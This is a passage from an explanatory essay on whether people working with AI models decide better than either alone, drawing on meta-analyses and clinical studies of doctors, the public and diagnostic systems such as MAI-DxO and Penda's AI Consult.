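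The law in many countries already reserves the choice of treatment to the patient, even when the doctor knows more. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor feared that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose the risks that matter to a patient, because the patient decides. The same reasoning would count against a model that left out an option to steer someone towards the better treatment.

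In this case, a model may therefore take over much of the doctor's part without taking over the patient's. Some patients will find the choice overwhelming and ask the doctor or the model to make it. The argument from autonomy allows this, provided they know what they are handing over. A judge may not delegate sentencing in this way, because the power to punish belongs to the public.

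## Whether a person with a model decides better than either alone

A patient may have the right to choose his own treatment even if he chooses badly. In other work, such as checking insurance claims, people often keep a human in charge because they expect the human and the model together to make fewer mistakes. Researchers can test that expectation where answers can be checked, and simple arithmetic shows what must be true for it to hold.

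### When review helps

In the most common arrangement, the model gives an answer and a person accepts or changes it. Suppose the model is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability w. Accuracy after review is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Here a(1 − w) is the share of right answers that survive review, and (1 − a)r is the share of answers that the reviewer repairs. Review improves on the model alone only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that

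r/w > a/(1 − a)

If a model is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones raises accuracy to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, because the better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. This reviewer breaks even when the model gives eight right answers for every wrong one (40/5 = 8), which is an accuracy of about 89%.

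| Model alone | After review | Ceiling | Highest w at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 82% | 17% |
| 80% | 84% | 88% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 94% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 97% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 0.4% |

The ceiling is the score the pair would get if somebody always picked whichever partner was right, assuming the person alone would correctly answer 40% of the cases the model gets wrong. It is never lower than the model's own score, which helps explain why people expect so much from combining the two. With a model that is right 90% of the time, always picking the right partner would add four points to the model's score, but the actual reviewer lowers it by half a point.

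On yes-or-no questions, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that this is necessary and sufficient for synergy if the model is the more accurate partner and any answer both agree on becomes the final one. They also collected counts from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Two of these studies illustrate the condition.

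| | Bowel endoscopy | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 77% | 76% |
| AI alone | 73% | 80% |
| Doctors with AI | 80% | 77% |
| AI errors that doctors avoided (r) | 42% | 66% |
| Right AI answers that doctors rejected (w) | 5.5% | 20% |
| r/w | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| a/(1 − a) | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The doctors reading knee scans avoided more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but their final score was lower than the AI's because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. Training reviewers only to catch errors could have the same effect.

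Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors trusted themselves too much, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Knee radiologists kept a wrong first answer in 84% of the cases where the AI was right, and gave up a right one in only 9% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The other three studies without synergy follow the same pattern. This is a different problem from the one Campagner and colleagues suggest, which is that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. The AI was simulated in some of the studies, including the one on knee scans, and none was a controlled test of these explanations.

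Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, though some mistakes often do more harm than others. With the 90% model above, in every 100 answers the reviewer corrects 4 wrong ones and spoils 4.5 right ones. If each corrected error was a missed cancer and each spoiled answer leads only to an unnecessary second scan, review is clearly worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

### How much of the possible gain people reach

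Two large studies from 2026 measured the highest accuracy a person and a model could reach together, and how close people came to it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three people counted as the human answer. The human answers were correct on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was correct on 65.3%. On another 12.7%, the people were right and the model was wrong, so always picking the right partner would have been correct on 78.0%.

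Shi and colleagues then tried to reach that ceiling with automatic rules that chose between the human's and the model's answers according to how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and partners, even the rule that happened to do best on the test scored 0.3 points below the better partner on average.

They also tried showing people three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, before asking for their own. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but people shared more of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model alone got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The list did not show which answer was the model's top answer. Even so, when that answer was wrong and one of the other two was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one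 set of questions and 16% on another. These comparisons were not randomised, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, but combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to ask a person. On questions where its confidence was low, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they rarely caught the model's errors.

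An organisation gains more from a reliable way to recognise the cases a model finds hard than from asking people to check every answer. Suppose a model gets 78 of 80 easy cases right and 12 of 20 hard ones, for a total of 90. The reviewer from the earlier example lowers the total to 89.5 by reviewing everything, but raises it to 92.6 by reviewing only the hard cases. Reviewing the hard cases helps because the override condition applies to each group separately, and a/(1 − a) is only 1.5 for the hard group.

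A person and a model can gain more by working together when the person knows something relevant that the model doesn't. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the possible gain from the gain achieved, and trace both to differences in information and ability between person and AI. In one experiment, people estimated house prices with help from an AI that had only tables of data, while the people also saw a photograph of each house. The photograph increased both the possible gain and the gain achieved, and people working with the AI did better than either alone.

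Hemmer and colleagues also point out that a joint answer can be better than either of the original answers. If a person values a house at $300,000, a model estimates $400,000 and the house sells for $350,000, the average of the two estimates is exactly right. Always choosing the more accurate partner's answer is therefore the best possible result only when the final answer has to be one of the original two.

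### Why confidence is a poor guide

When a person and a model disagree, following whichever is more confident can fail even if both are perfectly calibrated. A partner is calibrated if, for example, the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases where it gives "yes" a 70% chance. In this made-up set of 60 cases, the person and the model are both perfectly calibrated.

| Cases | Person's chance of "yes" | Model's chance of "yes" | Actual "yes" answers |
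|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86% | 86% | 40 |
| 10 | 86% | 30% | 3 |
| 10 | 30% | 86% | 3 |

The person alone gets 40 + 3 + 7 = 50 cases right, and so does the model. Following the more confident partner means answering "yes" every time, which gets 46 right, as does averaging the two estimates. The best rule here is to answer "yes" only when both estimates favour it, which gets 54 right, but nobody could know this without records of how such disagreements had turned out.

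Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two partners' calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no answer can do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common.

The exception is when one partner is calibrated and completely certain. Following that partner is then always safe, but even 95% confidence is not enough. One partner can therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, such as a formula's prediction that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. To gain more, the partners must either make independent errors or have data on when each tends to be right. Nobody can guarantee that a person and a model make independent errors, so Peng and colleagues recommend learning from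 joint results.

People also misjudge how much an AI's agreement should raise their confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one flag is known, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, it rises to 83.1%, so two flags can justify treatment even though either alone is weak evidence. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow on the same scan as the doctor, its agreement adds little, and a doctor who overlooks this will be far too confident.

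Amin and colleagues call the share of the model's information that the person already has the "overlap", and use it to work out when advice helps. Suppose a person knows 20 equally useful facts, including 80% of the facts the model uses. The person treats the model's estimate as independent, so they count the shared facts twice. For each estimate, the table gives the number of separate facts that would make an equally good one.

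| Facts the model uses | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 22.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 23.8 |

Advice from the weak model makes the person's estimate slightly worse, because double counting the shared facts adds more error than the two new facts remove. The middle row shows synergy, with the person and model together doing better than either alone. In the last row, the model has all of the person's facts and five more, so the person can only make its estimate worse. With less overlap, even a weak model helps, and with very high overlap, the two together are never best. In every case, a model that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person, unless people also get better at using it.

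A perfectly rational person would not double count. If they knew exactly how the model's errors related to their own, they would gain from any new information. Byun and Wilder's narrower condition applies when the person is unsure how good the model is.

### What the experiments found on average

The theory leaves open how often synergy occurs in practice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI that did not generate text. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

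People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One study in the review shows this especially clearly because its AI was equally accurate on two different tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
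| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, so people could improve on it only if r/w exceeded 2.7. It did for people who knew birds, but not for people judging hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. If so, human review works least well on the tasks where people most need a model's help.

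In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update limited to generative AI, which includes language models. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effects that allow the comparison, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, people with AI would score on average about 11 points higher than people alone and 7 points lower than the better of the two.

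The larger loss does not prove that people have become worse at using AI, since the intervals of the two reviews overlap and the tasks were different. But the same pattern appears with a new technology in a nearly separate set of studies, so the problem is probably not specific to one kind of software.

The comparison with AI alone comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments. In the rest, researchers did not report how the AI performed by itself, so a typical paper shows that AI helped people but not whether they improved on the AI's own performance. Results also varied widely between experiments, and removing eight unusual ones shrinks the average loss to −0.20. The average therefore does not predict how a particular arrangement will perform, which is a reason to test the arrangement before relying on it.

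### Dividing the work

The update also examines moderators, which are study features associated with better or worse results. People gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. They also gained more when it explained its answers (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link between explanations and synergy. This may be because explanations make people accept more of the AI's answers, which raises the score of someone weaker than the AI but cannot lift it above the AI's own score.

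Giving people and AI different parts of a task was linked to improvement over both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The 2024 review had found suggestive evidence of this, but only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance, too few for a firm result.

Dividing the work between a person and a model can help. In a hypothetical claims office, 70 of every 100 checks involve matching invoices and 30 involve judging whether a witness's account fits the damage.

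| | Invoices (70) | Accounts (30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 80% | 85% | 81.5 |
| Model does everything | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Model does invoices, person does accounts | 95% | 85% | 92 |

If the earlier reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, checked all of the model's work, the total would be only 86.5 correct answers. Dividing the work gives a higher total because nobody spoils the model's good answers on invoices, and nobody is influenced by its poor answers on witness accounts. But the model has then replaced people on 70 of the 100 checks. An arrangement can therefore augment an office's work overall while replacing human judgement in parts of it.

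The office has to know in advance which tasks the person does better and which the model does better, and this will change as models improve. If the next model gets 90% of the witness accounts right, a manager who keeps the old division of work will lose accuracy.

The evidence on division of labour is also weaker than the evidence for the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of moderators they tested. If someone tests 20 moderators that make no difference, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to split. Nobody can tell from these data whether dividing the work caused the better results.

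AI agents searched for the review's papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. They narrowed 15,495 records down to 420 papers, far more than a small team could read, and the review updates itself as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company checked random samples of the same size. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks are more reassuring about the numbers in the review than about whether the agents missed studies. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of the models in those papers are no longer current.

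### Practice with feedback

One reply to these findings is that researchers have mostly tested beginners. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the outcomes, and without outcomes people can hardly learn when to override the model.

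Studies with feedback tended to show more synergy, and the difference was clearest when the AI also explained its answers.

| | g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

This makes sense because a fluent explanation helps people only if they can find out when such explanations are wrong. It also fits the theorem by Peng and colleagues, because feedback provides the joint record, which confidence alone cannot provide.

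The evidence is still thin. The positive estimate rests on 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or better participants. Berger and colleagues also looked at individual cases in three studies and found that, when given informative signals, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them. This helps, but people who learn only to defer can at best match the AI's score.

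Feedback is also scarce outside the laboratory. A manager who hires one applicant never sees how the others would have done, unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the outcome the next day. On a judgement call, no outcome can show which choice was right. An organisation that wants its reviewers to learn will often have to create feedback, for example by mixing old cases with known answers into their work.

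### Conversation and one-way advice

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave an answer and the person accepted or rejected it. People who use a chatbot can also ask for its reasoning, point out a mistake or rephrase the question. This seems to make a considerable difference in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026). The study reanalyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models.

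| | Model alone | People alone | Estimated gain from working with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55.5% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 55.5% | 16 points |

People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. The weaker model did worse alone than most people but helped nearly as much as GPT-4o, so people cannot simply have copied its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as a gain from the joint process that neither partner's own contribution explains, which is not the same as beating the better of the two. Their main evidence is that people improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. The improvement was large enough to raise a 40% chance of a right answer to about 60%. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, people working with a model scored 4.6 points more than they would have by going with the more accurate partner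 on each question. People who were especially good at working with a model scored higher than they would have by always picking the right partner, so conversation can apparently produce right answers that neither partner started with.

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Almost all of their gains came on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. On average they still did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always picking the right partner.

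This is the best evidence so far that poor results with one-way advice need not carry over to conversation. It does not show that conversation caused the difference, though, because the two experiments used different questions and different AI systems. "Could not solve alone" also describes the model's performance in separate tests, so a person who rephrases a question may only be giving the model another chance to get it right, which software could do without a person.

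The study also suggests that organisations may be choosing the wrong reviewers. Skill at working with a model was only moderately related to skill at answering alone (a correlation of 0.34). People whose messages took more account of what information the model had and what else it needed did better with it, but no better alone. This link may not be causal, but it is a reason to choose reviewers by their results with the model. A court could do this with judges who override an algorithm.

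### What changes as models improve

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. A perfect partner could add 29 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 71% of the time, but only three to that of a model that is right 97% of the time. To break even with the more accurate model, a reviewer has to be more than 32 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

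The reviewer's task probably becomes harder too. A strong model's remaining errors are likely to be hard for people to spot, which lowers r, while w may stay the same. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people working with GPT-4o changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions. GPT-4o's own answer was right in most of these cases (5.6% of all questions). Better advice alone will not remove such mistakes, because they arise when people misunderstand or reject good advice.

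People may still improve on a model's decisions in some kinds of work. A model that is right 97% of the time on examination questions may be right only 70% of the time on a company's unusual cases, and whether a person's review helps depends on accuracy in the work at hand. People can also supply facts that the model lacks, as the participants who saw photographs of the houses did. But as models improve, the case for having a person check every answer weakens unless reviewers improve too.

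An organisation can find out whether its reviewers improve on the model's answers by giving them cases with known answers and counting how many of the model's errors they correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 such cases would contain only about five errors, too few to estimate the share that reviewers correct. The organisation would need to use many more cases or deliberately add wrong answers, and to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

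## What clinical studies found

Medicine has more tests of this kind than most fields because many past cases have a confirmed diagnosis, and researchers can give the same cases to doctors, to models and to doctors using models. Doctors with access to a model did no better than colleagues without access in one trial and clearly better in another. Members of the public who asked a model about a set of symptoms did worse than people who mostly searched the web.

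### Doctors with GPT-4 at hand

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had access to GPT-4.

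| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two groups of doctors differed by an estimated 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but this estimate is also uncertain (interval 2 to 30) because it comes from three runs through six cases.

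Nobody measured how much good advice the doctors received, so these scores don't show that they ignored it. The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case, with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The doctors had no training in prompting and could tell the model as much or as little as they liked. Goh and colleagues suggested that these differences might explain the gap. Doctors may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

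A similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, did find a benefit. In it, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to care for the patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 percentage points higher than those without. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. Many of the questions were judgement calls, so the scores measure agreement with a panel of experts, who had agreed beforehand on what a good answer should contain. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by reminding doctors of points that the panel had also thought of.

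### Two opinions and a comparison

A year after the first trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same six cases and scoring to test a more structured way of working. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to diagnose the case itself and comment on where its answer agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Each doctor had to paste the complete case into the model. Of the 70 doctors, 43 answered first and then consulted the model, while 27 could use it from the start.

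| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own first answers | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both arrangements clearly improved on the doctors' own answers, but neither beat the model working alone. The differences from the model's score were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the seven-point improvement may come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the model. The 75% comes from the same doctors' first answers, before they consulted the model, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

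The order made little difference to the overall score. Doctors who began with the model scored 3 points higher overall (interval −1.7 to 7.6) and 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). These parts matter most to a patient but account for only 4 of the 19 points per case. The other 15 are for a plausible list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, where a model that writes everything down has an advantage over a doctor with limited time. The 92% in the earlier trial is therefore also a less direct measure of whether GPT-4 would have chosen the right diagnosis and tests.

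Having the doctor answer first was supposed to let the model give an independent second opinion, but the doctor's diagnoses influenced the model's. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view. Even so, in a sample of cases, its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Hospital software could keep the model from repeating a doctor's mistakes by sending it the case without the doctor's diagnoses and showing its answer only after the doctor has answered.

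Starting with the model may carry a different risk. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that reading a model's fluent account of a case first can shape a doctor's thinking from the start, so that the doctor checks that account instead of forming their own. If they are right, doctors who start with the model should come up with fewer ideas of their own and miss more deliberately planted errors. The Stanford trial planted no errors, so the higher score it found for starting with the model does not rule out this risk.

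Doctors without AI scored almost the same in the two trials that used these six cases (74% and 75%). The model alone also scored almost the same in both trials. These similarities make it more likely that the new way of working helped. However, doctors in the later trial were more used to AI, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually willing to take a model's advice.

### What got lost between the public and the model

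Doctors usually know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how other people manage. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

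The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, most often the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
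| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 45% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The 45% is an estimate based on the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times the odds for people using a model.

Information was lost in both directions during the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 66–73% of their conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those 16. A doctor would normally ask questions to fill such gaps.

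More information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but at most half as many final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people then wrote down, 39% were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

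Fixing only one of these losses would not be enough. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and people had still included about half of those conditions in their final answers, just under half of the answers would have been right. The control group did about as well without a model.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Someone with no medical training who sees only one of these replies has little chance of telling whether it is correct.

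The participants were not ill, and real pain or fear might change how carefully people describe their symptoms. The models date from 2024, and current ones are more accurate and may ask better questions. But more medical knowledge alone would have helped little with naming conditions, since the models already identified nearly all of them when given the full scenario.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss problems that real people would have with it.

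### Cases that reveal themselves step by step

The Stanford cases came with the important facts already collected, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier Microsoft paper, tests this skill by turning 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI first sees a short summary and has to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a second model that reveals a finding only when asked for it. The exercises also count the cost of visits and tests.

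Microsoft's own system for such cases, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors that proposes diagnoses, chooses the next question or test, and revises its diagnoses after each result. Most medical AI instead receives all the information at once, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). *Science* published the results in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures.

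| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, doctors using textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system did much better than the doctors on these exercises. However, the doctors were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally refer such rare and confusing cases to specialists or a team. The emergency cases better represent everyday work, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

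All the cases were simulated, so there were no patient outcomes to measure. The gatekeeper also gave clear answers from a complete record, while the people in the British study often left out symptoms or did not know which ones mattered. Even a system that asks excellent questions may therefore do worse with a frightened patient.

A second study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in diagnosing patients from arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). This makes it less likely that models do well only on tidy teaching cases. But hospital staff still examined and questioned the patients, and the model worked from their written notes.

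Neither comparison shows how well doctors do when they use the system. The comparisons support letting AI make the diagnosis in similar conditions, but the trials of doctors with GPT-4 give little reason to assume that a doctor who consults MAI-DxO would reach 83%. Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. Google is already trying out its own system, AMIE, in real visits, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026).

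### A safety net in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes how clinicians used a language model with real patients at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, comes from Penda and OpenAI. It checks clinicians' notes as they write them, but the clinicians make every decision. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. Red means a likely serious error, and the clinician has to read the warning before going on.

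The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues estimate that, at Penda's volume of patients, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

This arrangement avoids several of the problems in the other studies. A trained clinician has already questioned the patient, so the model has a usable account of the case. The clinician doesn't have to decide when to ask for help or how to word the request. Because the model doesn't comment on most sound decisions, it has fewer chances to lead the clinician away from a right answer. Avoiding such changes is half of what review must do to improve accuracy.

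Penda had to encourage clinicians to act on the tool's warnings, and Korom and colleagues consider this essential to the result. The reviewers judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the notes and not in the care.

Evidence on patients' health is weaker. When asked later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect an effect. The health organisation PATH has since set up a randomised trial with Penda to measure patients' outcomes directly. The first study also did not test the model alone, so it cannot show whether clinicians using the model do better than the model would by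 itself.

### Should doctors and AI work apart?

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that doctors and AI should often work separately, citing trials in which doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. They make this argument in *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now* (2025), an essay in *The New York Times*, and *Beyond Assistance* (2025), an article for radiologists.

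*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' readings of chest X-rays on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the image. The study concluded that as long as doctors make these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a doctor or the AI rather than both.

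Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to split work between doctors and AI. The AI can go first, for example by gathering the relevant history from a patient's records before a radiologist reads the scan. The doctor can go first, interviewing and examining the patient, and leave later work such as drafting the report to the AI. Or a hospital can divide the cases, so that the AI alone clears plainly normal X-rays and doctors read the rest. Utah's acne pilot resembles the third, since the AI handles a narrow set of simple cases.

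One reply to Rajpurkar and Topol is that the disappointing trials tested poor forms of collaboration. When the Stanford researchers gave the model the whole case and had it compare its answer with the doctor's, doctors scored about as well as the model. This only partly answers Rajpurkar and Topol, because doctors in that trial spent more than ten minutes on each case without improving on the model's score. If the same held in a clinic, doctors might do more good by spending that time with another patient.

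Goh and colleagues warned against using their AI-alone result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case. In a study that Rajpurkar co-wrote, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 63% when it had to interview a simulated patient instead of reading a summary. Rajpurkar and Topol cite this as a reason to let the doctor go first. Their argument is good for now, but MAI-DxO's results suggest that models are getting better at asking questions.

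MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, supports dividing the cases. An AI scored each mammogram for risk. Most scans then went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every scan. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. However, a radiologist still looked at every scan and could see the areas that the AI had marked as suspicious. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide where doctors should spend their time, but it did not test letting AI clear scans alone.

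Dividing cases between the AI and doctors also makes some mistakes harder to find. If the AI wrongly clears an X-ray, no doctor sees it unless the hospital checks a random sample. Doctors who no longer read routine cases may also get out of practice, and a study of colonoscopy gives some support to this concern.

### Why the results differ

| | Who used the model | What the model saw | Who gave an opinion first | Result |
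|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Doctors | Whatever the doctor typed | Up to the doctor | No clear gain |
| Everett and colleagues | Doctors | The whole written case | Doctor or model | Gain of 7–10 points |
| Bean and colleagues | The public | Whatever the person mentioned | Usually the model | Worse than the control group at naming conditions |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | The clinician's notes | Clinician | Fewer errors |
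| MAI-DxO study | Nobody | Whatever it asked for | No shared decision | AI far ahead of doctors |

The information the model received probably explains more of the results than any other factor. In the British study, the models recognised 95% of conditions from the full text but missed many of them in conversation, which is direct evidence that missing information made their performance worse. The two trials that used the same six cases fit this explanation, since doctors gained more when they had to paste in the whole case. But the trial with that requirement also had the model compare the two opinions, so the trials can't show how much each change contributed.

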